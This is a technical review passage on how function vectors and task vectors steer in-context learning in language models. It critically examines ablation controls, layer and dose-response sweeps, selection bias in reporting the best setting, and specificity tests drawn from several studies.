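### Random heads and other tasks

The opposite error is to conclude that the model needs a head's information when the replacement has only disrupted later layers. Suppose a head outputs nearly the same large vector for every prompt, and later layers have adapted to it during training. That output contains no information about the task, but replacing it with zeros could still ruin the answers.

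Removing random heads is a partial control, as long as they resemble the selected ones. If removing 20 random heads lowers accuracy as much as removing the 20 selected ones, the drop is not evidence that the model needs the selected heads in particular. Li and Subramani matched their random sets to each circuit in the number and type of components. In most of their tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the random set. The main exception was evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)".

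Removing the selected heads can hurt a task more than removing random heads even if the selected heads aren't specific to that task, because every task may need them. Li and Subramani tested for specificity with six tasks, including addition, the sentences about names, and multiple-choice science questions. They used two automatic methods to find the 10% of components that mattered most for each prompt. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task lost without its own circuit minus the average it lost without each of the other tasks' circuits.

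| Circuits made of | Share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons | 78.4–88.6% | 0.7–5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9–4.5% | 26.8–29.4 points |

The ranges cover the two methods. Circuits of whole components were consistent from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they included few of the neurons that mattered for any one prompt. Much of the overlap between tasks came from multilayer perceptrons. In one Llama 3.2 model, one of the methods found 17 components shared by all six circuits, and 14 were multilayer perceptrons. Attention heads considered by themselves may therefore be more specific than these circuits.

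Todd and colleagues use the same heads for every task's function vector, so some overlap between tasks is built in. Removing those heads can show that in-context learning needs them, but not that they carry the antonym task in particular. The heads also seem to have other functions. When Kapl and colleagues ablated 9% of all heads, chosen by function-vector score, the models became worse at predicting ordinary web text, which rarely presents a task as a list of examples.

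A more specific test keeps the heads active and changes only their task information. On a prompt with antonym pairs and the query "empty", a researcher could replace the selected heads' outputs with their averages from English-to-French prompts. If the heads carry the task, "full" should become less likely and "vide" more likely. Replacing the outputs with their antonym averages should leave "full" as the answer. General damage to the model could make "full" less likely, but it wouldn't explain a consistent shift towards French.

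The kind of error a model makes helps show what it has lost, which a fall in accuracy alone does not. Yang, Cho and Inoue similarly argue in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* that ablation measures how much a component matters, but not how it contributes. They distinguish recognising the set of possible labels from learning the task itself. In sentiment classification, for example, a model that has lost the set of labels might answer with an unrelated word, while one that has lost only the rule for choosing between them might still answer "positive" or "negative" but choose wrongly.

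## At which layer and strength does the vector work, and what does the pattern mean?

To insert a vector $v$, a researcher has to choose a layer $\ell$ and a multiplier $\alpha$:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

In a layer sweep, researchers fix the multiplier, insert the vector at one layer at a time and plot the accuracy for each layer. In a strength sweep, they fix the layer, vary the multiplier and plot the accuracy as a dose-response curve. They use both sweeps to find an effective layer and multiplier, but they also treat the shape of the curves as evidence of how the vector works.

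### Layer sweeps

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors raised zero-shot accuracy most when added in early or middle layers. In late layers the effect fell sharply to almost zero. This pattern held across tasks and models, and the fall was steepest in the largest models. They inferred that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers. If it only shifted the model's state towards the answer word, they argued, it would work equally well at any layer, including the last, because the residual stream would carry the shift to the output.

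Hendel and colleagues found that their task vectors worked best in the middle layers, at a similar layer in LLaMA models of different depths. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also reports the strongest effects in middle layers.

The method partly explains why task vectors work best in the middle layers. Before the first layer, the residual stream at the final arrow represents only the arrow, so replacing it with the same state from another prompt changes nothing. After the last layer, that state already determines the next word, so the patched model answers the dummy query ("cowardly" for "brave") whatever the real query is. If task vectors work, they have to work somewhere in between, so the height of the peak is more informative than the fact that it lies in the middle.

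The method doesn't explain the late-layer drop in the effect of function vectors in this way, because Todd and colleagues add the same vector at each layer without deleting anything. The drop is therefore good evidence that the vector depends on later layers for its effect. Shih and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, where a vector that worked well at an early layer had no clear effect when added after the final layer. They don't rely on this result because a numerical check elsewhere in the same experiment narrowly failed.

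However, the fall could also occur if the later computation were linear. For example, the middle layers might rotate the vector until it points towards the right kind of answer. Rotation is linear, but a vector inserted after those layers would not be rotated, so it would fail.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* gives some evidence for this alternative. The study starts with an arbitrary vector and trains it by gradient descent to make the right answers as probable as possible, rather than extracting a vector from the model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, these learned vectors beat both kinds of extracted vector at every layer and still worked to some extent in late layers. The later layers acted on them in a largely linear way, rotating vectors inserted early towards directions associated with the task's answers and mostly stretching vectors inserted late. Late layers can therefore use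 some vectors, though not the extracted ones. But a learned vector may work differently in late layers, for instance by favouring the task's possible answers. This could raise accuracy considerably on four of the study's seven main datasets, which are classification tasks with only a few labels.

The late fall could also reflect the vector's relative size. The residual stream tends to grow longer as layers add to it, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller part of it in later layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a 2-billion-parameter model, the length of the residual stream rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. A layer sweep with a fixed multiplier therefore changes both the layer and the vector's relative strength.

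Todd and colleagues have a better argument for nonlinear computation, which doesn't depend on the layer curve. If adding $v$ to the representation of "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then adding it twice would change nothing, so $v$ would have to be zero. A similar argument applies to the model's output. Suppose that without the vector the model repeats the query, answering "big" to "big" and "small" to "small". If all the later computation is linear, the vector changes each word's score by the same amount whatever the query, so it can correct one of these answers but not both. This argument applies to antonyms but not to tasks such as naming capitals, where the answers are never also queries.

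Nadaf compared the layers where vectors work with the layers where the answer becomes readable. In the base version of Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, the best layer for inserting the capitals vector was 6.5 on average. Across models, the right answer did not always become readable from the residual stream, and when it did, this usually happened at layer 22 or later. Nadaf concludes that the vector starts a process that takes many layers to complete.

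Nadaf also read out the most probable words at each layer while the vector was active. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the vector for naming an object's colour raised the share of queries with the right answer among the top ten words from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the base Llama model, the share for capitals did not exceed 7.8% at any layer, although accuracy with the vector reached 88%. Nadaf attributes the difference to two mechanisms, but the scoring may explain part of it. A readout after the last layer gives only the model's prediction for the next word, whereas Nadaf's accuracy measure counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens. The Llama model may often have produced other words before the capital.

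### Dose-response curves

The shape of a dose-response curve may suggest how a vector works, but each shape has more than one explanation:

| Shape | What it might suggest | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Graded (the effect rises steadily) | The vector adds evidence for the task, and later layers weigh it | The vector makes likely answers steadily more probable |
| Threshold (no effect, then a sudden rise) | The vector switches on a stored procedure | The right answer's score rises steadily but changes the top answer only once it overtakes the others |
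| Inverted U (a rise, then a fall) | The vector works within a certain range and disrupts the model beyond it | Almost any vector disrupts the model if it is long enough |

The metric can also create or hide a threshold. For example, suppose a model chooses between "full" and "vacant", where the logit of "full" starts 4 below that of "vacant" and each unit of strength raises it by 1. At strengths of 0, 2, 4 and 6, the probability of "full" is 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The logit difference rises in a straight line, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, and accuracy on this query jumps from 0 to 100% just above a strength of 4. Averaging over queries can hide such jumps, because average accuracy rises smoothly if each query has a sharp threshold at a different strength.

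*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports steering models towards personality traits with multipliers from 1 to 20. Automated raters judged that the traits became stronger at first, peaked at low to moderate multipliers and then weakened. The coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily as the multiplier increased. A few traits, mainly to do with formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. The decline at high strength probably comes from general damage to the model, so it is weak evidence about what the vector contains.

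None of these shapes shows what a vector encodes, because vectors that encode different things can produce the same curve. For example, a vector that encodes a general bias towards capital cities and one that encodes the capitals task could both raise accuracy gradually and ruin the output at a high enough strength. A curve is more informative alongside curves for control vectors of equal norm.

A curve is also hard to summarise in one number. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that the slope of the whole curve and the effect at one chosen strength rank vectors in the same way only if the effect is proportional to the strength, which was not the case in its own measurements. It recommends comparing the strengths that produce the same effect. For example, two vectors may both reach 98% accuracy at a multiplier of 4, but if one reaches 50% at a multiplier of 1 and the other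 only at 2, the first is twice as potent.

Multipliers aren't comparable between models either. In Nadaf's experiments, the vectors had lengths of 277 to 283 in Gemma 2 but only 9.7 to 12.6 in Mistral. Some studies also scale the multiplier by the length of the residual stream vector. In *Look Before You Steer*, this scaling made the steering about 2.5 times as strong at layer 24 as at layer 22 for the same set of multipliers, and the text became incoherent. Without a correction, the incoherence would look like a property of the layer.

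### Reporting the best setting

After a sweep, researchers often report only the layer and multiplier with the highest accuracy. This overstates how well the vector works, because the highest result is usually partly luck. Suppose a vector's true accuracy is 50% at each of 30 layers, and the researcher tests each layer on 50 queries. The random error at each layer has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best layer will score about 64% on average. With eight multipliers at each layer, the best of the 240 settings will score about 70% on average. In practice the bias is smaller, because neighbouring settings tested on the same queries make similar errors.

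Separate calibration prompts remove this bias. The researcher uses them to choose the setting, then fixes it and measures accuracy on new prompts:

$$(\ell^*, \alpha^*) = \arg\max_{\ell,\,\alpha} A_{\text{calibration}}(\ell, \alpha), \qquad \text{reported accuracy} = A_{\text{test}}(\ell^*, \alpha^*)$$

Hendel and colleagues chose their layer in this way. Todd and colleagues used a fixed rule, about a third of the way through the layers, which leaves much less room for luck than choosing a layer separately for every task. Shih and colleagues used 45 prompts to build each vector, 32 to choose the layer and multiplier, and 64 new ones for their main comparison.

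Nadaf tried multipliers from 0.5 to 5, searched more finely around the best one, and reported the highest accuracy over all multipliers and layers. Nadaf also found that steering lowered average accuracy on a task in at most 1% of cases. But a vector that lowers accuracy under most settings and barely changes it under a few would still look harmless, because the reported accuracy comes from the best setting.

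Calibration prompts don't remove every kind of selection bias. If a researcher tests ten tasks and studies only the one where steering works best, the accuracy on new prompts is a fair estimate for that task but not for the other nine.

### Differences between models

Da Silva and colleagues searched far more settings than the original studies. For function vectors they tried every layer, eight multipliers from 0.5 to 64 and eight numbers of heads from 2 to 1,024. In a model with 32 layers, this gives 2,048 settings. The table shows the percentage of pairings of a model with a task in which the best setting reached a given share of the accuracy from five examples:

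| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, near-original settings | Function vector, full search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| At least 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

They chose the best setting using the same 50 word pairs on which they evaluated the function vectors, and they describe their estimates as optimistic. Some of the gain from the full search is therefore probably luck. But this bias makes the failures more convincing, because in 24% of the pairings, function vectors did not reach half of the five-example accuracy even with about 2,000 attempts.

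The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Task vectors often had high accuracy at their best layer but low accuracy on average over all layers, so the choice of layer matters heavily. Choosing the layer a third of the way through the model may work for GPT-J but fail for other models.

The number of heads needed also varied. On capitals, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with a vector from only two heads, whereas one Mistral model kept improving until the vector included 512 heads, half of the model's total. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions with function vectors on average, but worse with task vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but function vectors did especially badly in one of them, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

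Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, context lengths and other design features, but found no clear pattern that explained the differences. The models also differ in training data, which they couldn't control. Failure in one model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no internal representation of the task, because it may have one that neither method extracts.

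### The size of an effective vector

If a function vector restores the state that the model reaches on its own when it does the task, then copying that natural state into another run should work, and the vector should work at natural scale, meaning the size of the change the model itself makes. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions.

The two tasks were past tense in Qwen 2.5 7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama 3.1 8B. Each query had a correct prompt and a shuffled-label prompt with the same ten inputs. Every intervention took place in the shuffled run, at the last token. The settings chosen earlier with the calibration prompts were layer 7 and a multiplier of 15 for Qwen, and layer 8 and a multiplier of 10 for Llama.

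They scored each intervention by its effect on the margin

$$M = \ln P(\text{right answer}) - \ln P(\text{alternative answer})$$

where the alternative is the right answer to a different query. For the past tense of "jump", it might be "walked" rather than "jumped". Raising the probability of all past-tense verbs equally would therefore not improve the score. On the other hand, the score also doesn't show whether the model prefers "jumped" to "jump".

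For prompt $i$, let $\Delta_i(c)$ be the rise in the margin caused by intervention $c$. Let $G_i$ be the rise when researchers replace the state at the last token with the state from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. Dividing the total rise for the intervention by the total for this reference, over all $n$ prompts, gives the normalised effect:

$$E(c) = \frac{\Delta_1(c) + \dots + \Delta_n(c)}{G_1 + \dots + G_n}$$

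An effect of 0% means no average improvement, and 100% means as much as the reference intervention. Higher values are possible.

| Intervention in the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| State from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its calibrated strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
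| Function vector at natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Both predictions failed. The natural state had almost no effect when the researchers inserted it at one layer, and the vector had almost none at natural scale. The effective vectors were 210.8 and 20.2 units long, about 77 and 26 times the median natural changes of 2.74 and 0.78. Shih and colleagues conclude that a vector can steer a model without recreating the state the model naturally reaches at that layer.

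The percentages for the two models are not directly comparable, because the reference effect was larger in Qwen (4.41) than in Llama (2.64). In absolute terms, the function vector raised the margin slightly more in Qwen, by about 2.4 compared with 2.2 in Llama. The reference is also less informative than it may seem, because it includes the last layer and so reproduces the correct prompt's output for the answer's first token, whatever happened in the middle layers.

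The weak effect at natural scale is close to what a proportional response would produce, so it isn't good evidence of a threshold. Dividing 54.4% by 77 gives 0.7%, exactly the effect measured in Qwen. Dividing 82.4% by 26 gives 3.2%, which is within the uncertainty of the result for Llama (−0.2 to 3.5%). But two points can't establish that the whole curve is straight. In a supplementary test, Shih and colleagues removed the part of the vector that should matter if the model responded linearly to small changes. The rest worked about as well as before, with effects of 54.5% and 79.6%. This suggests a nonlinear response, but the test was part of the same experiment as the failed numerical check.

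The choice of layer also makes the ratios of 77 and 26 hard to interpret. Shih and colleagues built the Qwen vector from three heads in layers 16 to 18 and the Llama vector from a single head in layer 13, but they inserted the vectors at layers 7 and 8. In an ordinary run, those heads produce their output after layers 7 and 8, so the natural change at those layers can't include the information used to build the vectors. The natural change might be much larger after layer 18.

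It might be better to compare the inserted vectors with the average output of the heads themselves. The multipliers made the vectors 15 and 10 times as long as that output, which is still a very large change. Such high multipliers may have been needed because the vectors came from so few heads and had to make up for the absence of any other heads that normally contribute to the task.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task and one layer per model, and that they chose both because steering worked there. The results therefore concern how steering works when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds. The two cases also differ in task, model, layer and strength, so the experiment can't show which of these caused any difference in the results.

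### Subtracting the vector again

A vector could work by starting a process that continues without it. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. The subtraction doesn't remove what the layers in between added in response to the vector. If those layers have turned the vector into a lasting task state, the model should still do the task.

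The experiment tested seven vectors per model, the ones that clearly worked out of eight built from four word tasks. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector soon after adding it removed its task-specific effect. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction was delayed until layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or layers 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By then, comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer, starting at layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a vector added early quickly produces a task state that no longer depends on it.

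This counts against the version of the trigger account in which the vector sets off a process at once and is no longer needed, but not against a version in which later layers use the vector as a function reference. The residual stream carries the vector forward until something subtracts it, so an early subtraction would remove the reference before those layers could use it. The timing fits this explanation. In the two cases with known heads, the heads normally produce their output in layers 13 to 18, so the layers that use this output should come later. On this reading, inserting the vector at layer 7 or 8 delivers it earlier than the heads would.

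### Could a distributed task state explain the failures?

One objection is that the one-layer test is too strict. The model may hold information about the task at several token positions, or build it up over several layers. Copying the state at one position and one layer would then fail even if the model had a task state. Shih and colleagues accept this objection. In their one-layer test, the earlier tokens kept their states from the shuffled prompt, and all later heads still drew on those tokens. The heads in layers 13 to 18 would therefore have received the wrong pairs and produced the wrong output, even if they normally carry the whole task.

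Hendel and colleagues' results make the reply more plausible. They also copied a natural state at one position and one layer, without a multiplier, and kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy from real examples. However, they had chosen the layer because this kind of patch worked there, and they inserted the state into a prompt with no examples, so later heads had no wrong pairs to draw on. Nadaf's vectors also suggest that steering doesn't always need a very large change to the activations. Each vector is an average difference between prompts with and without examples, so a multiplier of 1 corresponds to the average natural change, and the main sweep went no higher than 5.

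The reply is a sound objection to the conclusion that the model has no natural task state, but Shih and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. It doesn't show that their steering vector is a copy of such a state. If the task state is spread over many positions and layers, no single vector added at one point is the model's own encoding of the task, however well it steers.

Two further experiments could help decide between these possibilities. The first is to repeat the one-layer patch at every layer. Patching after the last layer must fully restore the answer's first token, so the effect has to rise at some layer. A sharp rise just after the selected heads, before the answer becomes readable, would suggest that these heads bring the task information to the last token. The second is to restore the outputs of all the selected heads together, each in its own layer and at its natural strength.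 If that made the model do the task, the state would be distributed over layers but still confined to a few known components.

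## Is the effect specific to the named task?

A vector can raise accuracy on a task without being specific to it. It might induce a similar task whose answers are sometimes the same. It might also disturb the model as any vector of the same length would, or raise the probability of a list of likely answers. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

### A similar task

A forum post from August 2026, *The Imposters Among Us*, describes vectors that passed three common checks but still induced the wrong task. Each task was to move a month forward by $k$ places, with $k$ from 0 to 11. For $k = 3$, a prompt to Llama 3.2 3B might contain "March → June" and "April → July", and the right answer to "November" would be "February". The researchers extracted a function vector for each $k$ using Todd and colleagues' method, first with examples from all 12 months and then with five smaller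 sets of months.

The checks covered the model's competence, the vectors' stability and their causal effect. With examples in the prompt, the model got every shift right at least 38% of the time. Without them, it averaged 8% because it repeated the query, which is right only for $k = 0$. Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Adding even the worst-performing set of vectors to zero-shot prompts raised average accuracy over the 12 shifts from 8% to 26%.

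The answers themselves revealed the problem. With vectors from four of the smaller sets, the model mostly gave the month just before or just after the query. For $k = 5$, the right answer to "October" is "March", but the model would answer "September" or "November". The post measures this with a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \text{share of right answers} - \text{share of adjacent months}$$

Suppose a researcher tests the vector for $k = 5$ on all 12 months, and the model gives the right month twice, a month next to the query month nine times and another answer once. The margin is $2/12 - 9/12 = -0.58$. The margin can range from +1, when every answer is right, to −1, when every answer is a month next to the query month. The post averages the margin over $k = 2$ to $10$. It leaves out 0, 1 and 11 because for those shifts the right answer is the query month itself or one next to it.

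| Months used in examples | Average number of distinct months per prompt | Accuracy from examples on the hardest shift | Margin of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

With the September–December vectors, about 95% of answers were adjacent months. This rose to 100% when the queries also came from those four months, so unfamiliar queries can't explain the failure. None of the 672 combinations of layer, strength and vector settings that the researchers tried gave a positive margin.

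The average accuracy hid this because three of the 12 shifts are easy to get right. If the vectors for 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, average accuracy would be 3/12, or 25%, close to the 26% observed. The observed 26% also suggests that the post goes too far in saying that the vectors ignore $k$ completely. If every vector produced one of the two adjacent months at random, it would be right half the time for $k = 1$ and $k = 11$ and never otherwise, and average accuracy would be 8%, no better than the model without the vectors.

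The model itself could do the shifts from the same prompts, even for months that didn't appear in the examples. Information about $k$ therefore affected the answer, but the averaged outputs of the selected heads didn't contain enough of it to induce the task. Other heads may have carried it, or the selected heads may have carried it in a form that depended on the query and cancelled out in the average. Extracting a vector only from prompts that the model solves, as Todd and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this failure.

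The post attributes the failure to the small number of distinct months in each prompt, which it says may leave the task ambiguous, so that the vector defaults to the familiar tasks of naming the next or previous month. This explanation is doubtful because a single example such as "September → February" already rules out an adjacent month. The four failing sets also consisted of consecutive months, so the experiment doesn't show whether the failure came from using few months or neighbouring ones. Four months spread over the year would be a better test. Alternatively, the 12 vectors may mostly contain a general signal to answer with a month. The post reports that a shared component made up 80 to 95% of them and that $k$ added only a small correction, which a narrow set of examples might weaken further.

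These results come from one small model and one family of tasks. The researchers also tried Hendel and colleagues' method, but its vectors didn't work for the middle shifts with any set of months, so they couldn't compare the two methods. The post is good evidence that a stable, effective vector can induce the wrong task, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Any large vector

The vectors that Shih and colleagues used were many times larger than the natural change in the model's activations, so they might have worked through their size alone. To test this, the researchers replaced each vector with four equal-norm controls, inserted at the same layer:

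- the difference between the model's states on the correct and shuffled versions of the same prompt;
- the average of 45 such differences from other prompts;
- the function vector for another task;
- a random direction.

The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of restoring the correct prompt's states at the chosen layer and all later layers. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Inserted direction | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, past tense |
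|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 82.4% (59.6 to 108.4) | 54.4% (38.4 to 72.0) |
| Difference for the same prompt | −10.1% (−32.5 to 9.4) | 61.2% (39.1 to 85.6) |
| Average difference | 8.5% (−8.5 to 24.4) | 61.3% (33.2 to 93.3) |
| Another task's function vector | −2.8% (−26.9 to 19.2) | 66.5% (50.5 to 84.1) |
| Random direction | −31.6% (−50.1 to −17.4) | 17.5% (9.0 to 27.0) |

In Llama, only the right function vector had a large positive effect, which is good evidence of specificity among these directions. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the right one. This is the strongest evidence against the Qwen vector's specificity, because the two difference vectors are weaker controls: they come from past-tense prompts and may carry the task themselves. The random direction had about a third of the function vector's effect, so part of the improvement may have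 come from making a large change to the activations, whatever its direction.

Shih and colleagues chose the layer and strength to suit the function vector, which put the controls at a slight disadvantage and makes the Qwen result more convincing. They describe the contrast as a difference between models, but the choice of task could also explain it. Their score compares the right answer with the answer to a different query, so any vector that made the model pay more attention to the query could raise the score in the past-tense task, where "jumped" contains "jump". Spanish translations usually resemble the English query much less. Running both tasks in both models would help settle this.

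Another limitation is that the random control used only one direction for each model. The intervals describe how much the effect varies between prompts, not between random directions. A researcher would need to test many random directions to know how unusual an effect of 54.4% or 82.4% is.

A vector can be specific to a behaviour without being the only vector that produces it or the model's usual representation of it. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) reports hundreds of vectors at right angles to one another that each made a model write code. The 129th produced Python, and the 893rd apparently produced JavaScript.

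### A list of likely answers

If a vector works by promoting a list of answers, applying the logit lens to it may reveal the list. The logit lens converts an activation into the word probabilities the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

Hendel and colleagues found some words that described the task rather than answering it. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the top 20 words included "English" and "translate" for French-to-English translation, and "alphabet" and "preceding" for the previous-letter task. None of these words appeared in the prompts. In GPT-J, the words were more often possible answers, such as "London" and "Paris" for capitals, or "getting" and "working" for "-ing" forms. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the capitals vector gave mostly single letters and words like "the" and "in".

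The descriptive words are weak evidence that a vector can contain information about the task. The researchers picked them out of longer lists that also contained "Mason", "Santi" and "Wiel", and a reader who knows the task can often find a related word among 20. A vector can also work when its words are uninformative. The Pythia vector for "-ing" forms raised accuracy from 0% to 86%, although "ing" was the only obvious answer fragment in its list.

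Todd and colleagues' vectors show a similar mixture. The past-tense vector gave "received" and "changed", and the plurals vector gave "cards" and "stocks". The antonym vector gave words related to opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", while the French vector gave mostly fragments and symbols.

Each vector was rebuilt from its 100 most probable words, and then from all 50,000 or so in GPT-J's vocabulary, to test whether these words were enough to induce the task.

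| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The version with 100 words is the better test of the answer-list explanation. Its results leave that explanation plausible for capitals and perhaps for half of the effect on plurals, but not for the other tasks. The version with all words is harder to interpret because the vector has only 4,096 numbers, so 50,000 word probabilities nearly determine it, apart from its length. A vector that matches them all may work simply because it is close to the original, whether or not the words matter. The high accuracy on antonyms and French therefore doesn't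 support the answer-list explanation.

Todd and colleagues also measured which words became more probable when they added a vector to particular queries. With the capitals vector and the query "South Africa", the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria" rose by 4.7, and that of "London" by 1.3. With "Syria", the increases were 4.9 for the first token of "Damascus" and 2.2 for "London".

These figures are inconsistent with a fixed list, in which the vector adds a set amount to each word's logit whatever the query. If it did, "Pretoria" would always gain 3.4 more than "London". With "Syria" as the query, "Pretoria" would then rise by 5.6, more than "Damascus" did. But "Pretoria" wasn't among the five tokens that rose most, so the vector's effect on a word must depend on the query.

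However, the other tokens with the largest increases appear to begin the names of other cities in the same country, such as Johannesburg and Durban, or Raqqa and Aleppo. The vector may therefore induce a broader task, such as naming an important city in the country. One could test this on countries whose largest city isn't the capital, such as Australia and Turkey, by counting how often the model gives the capital and how often it gives the largest city.

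Another control compares tasks that have the same possible answers. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from the same sequences, including months, weekdays and letters, with the pairs reversed. Given "December", GPT-J answered "December" without a vector, "January" with the next-item vector and "November" with the previous-item vector. Vectors that encoded only a list of months couldn't produce this difference, because the list is the same for both tasks. As with antonyms, the results also count against the idea that the vector adds a fixed shift to each word, because 12 equal shifts would have to lead from December back to December, which is possible only if each shift is zero.

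### Steering when the answer is not readable

Nadaf applied the logit lens to the models' ordinary activations as well as to vectors. For 12 tasks in six models, Nadaf measured how often the first token of the right answer was among the ten most probable at any layer of a zero-shot run, and compared this rate with accuracy under a function vector. Both measures exceeded 10% in 58 of the 72 task-model combinations. Only accuracy under the vector did so in ten, only the logit-lens rate in three, and neither in one. The largest gap was for naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, where accuracy under the vector was 96% and the logit-lens rate was 4.7%.

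Nadaf takes the ten cases as evidence that vectors contain instructions for a computation, not answers. However, in one of them, hypernyms in the base Llama model, average accuracy with the vector was 8.5%, below the 10% threshold. Nadaf also states that steering did at least as well as the logit lens for every task in every model, but the full results contain exceptions. In the base Mistral model, for example, English-to-Spanish answers were 100% readable with the logit lens, while accuracy with the vector was 92%.

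The right answer can rank above every other possible answer without being among the model's most probable words. After "The capital of France is", the ten most probable words might all be words like "the", "a" and "located", while "Paris" could be in 20th place and still be ahead of every other capital. A vector that raised the scores of all capitals equally would then produce the right answer. To test for this, a researcher would have to check where the right answer ranks among the possible answers, not among all words.

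Nadaf also tried more powerful ways of reading the answer. One method rescaled and shifted each number in the residual stream before applying the logit lens, but it recovered the answer in only one of 14 unreadable cases (the paper's count differs between analyses). Another trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the residual stream and tested it on unseen queries. To pass, the network had to beat an identical control network, trained on randomly reassigned answers, by at least 5 percentage points. It passed in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, the right answer was among the network's top ten predictions 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control.

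For the colours of objects, the control networks had the right answer in their top ten at least as often as the real networks did, 88 to 99% of the time compared with 82 to 88%. There are few common colours, so a network can list most of them without using the query. Without the controls, the real networks' accuracy would have looked like success. A colour vector could benefit from the same shortcut, and comparing its accuracy with that of a zero-shot prompt wouldn't reveal this.

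The five cases in which the network failed are weak evidence that the answer was absent from the vector. Three of them concern colours, where the control was already so accurate that the real network had little room to do better. The networks also did badly at predicting words they hadn't seen as answers during training. In the base Llama model, the network had the right past tense in its top ten only 5.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the logit lens.

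### Reassigned answers

A vector might carry a signal to give the right answer whatever the task is. Shih and colleagues tested this by keeping the task the same and changing which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer. For instance, "A" might be the right reply in one version of a prompt and "B" in another.

Let $g_0$ be the vector's effect on the preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is right, and $g_1$ its effect on the same preference when label 1 is right. The researchers split these effects into two parts:

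$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

$S$ measures how much the vector favours the right answer, and $T$ measures how much it favours one label regardless of which answer is right. A vector that always favoured the right answer by 1 would give $g_0 = 1$ and $g_1 = -1$, so $S = 1$ and $T = 0$. One that always favoured label 0 by 1 would give $S = 0$ and $T = 1$.

| Model | Vectors tested | $S$ (95% interval) | $T$ |
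|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 | −0.315 (−0.391 to −0.236) | −1.094 |
| Llama | 5 | −0.250 (−0.278 to −0.218) | 0.225 |

$S$ was negative in both models, so on average the vectors pushed slightly away from the right answer. In Qwen, they favoured label 1 whichever label was right. Without a vector, Qwen followed the reassignment in 93.3% of cases and Llama in 70.3%. $S$ was even more negative in the cases that a model solved under both assignments.

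This is good evidence against a general "right answer" signal but not against task content, because a vector that represents translation into Spanish wouldn't be expected to favour "A" or "B". A reassignment that tests for task content would have to change the task while keeping the same answer words, as with the tasks of naming the next and previous month.

### Matching the control to the explanation

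| Explanation | Control | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The vector induces a similar task | Count both tasks' answers on queries where they differ | The named task's answers are much more common |
| Any large vector would work | Many random directions and other tasks' vectors, all of equal length | The controls have much weaker effects |
| The vector promotes likely answers | Vectors for tasks with the same queries and the same possible answers | Each vector produces its own task's answers |
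| The vector signals "give the right answer" | Reassign the labels that stand for the answers | The effect doesn't move to the newly right label |

Random directions are a poor substitute for other tasks' vectors because they lack the structure that real vectors share. *The Imposters Among Us* compared two ways of setting the threshold that a score had to exceed to count as better than chance. One used the highest score from 300 sets of randomly generated data, and the other used the real vectors with their values of $k$ shuffled. The two thresholds were similar in most tests, but the one from random data was about 150 times lower than the one from shuffled vectors in two tests and 100 times higher in another.

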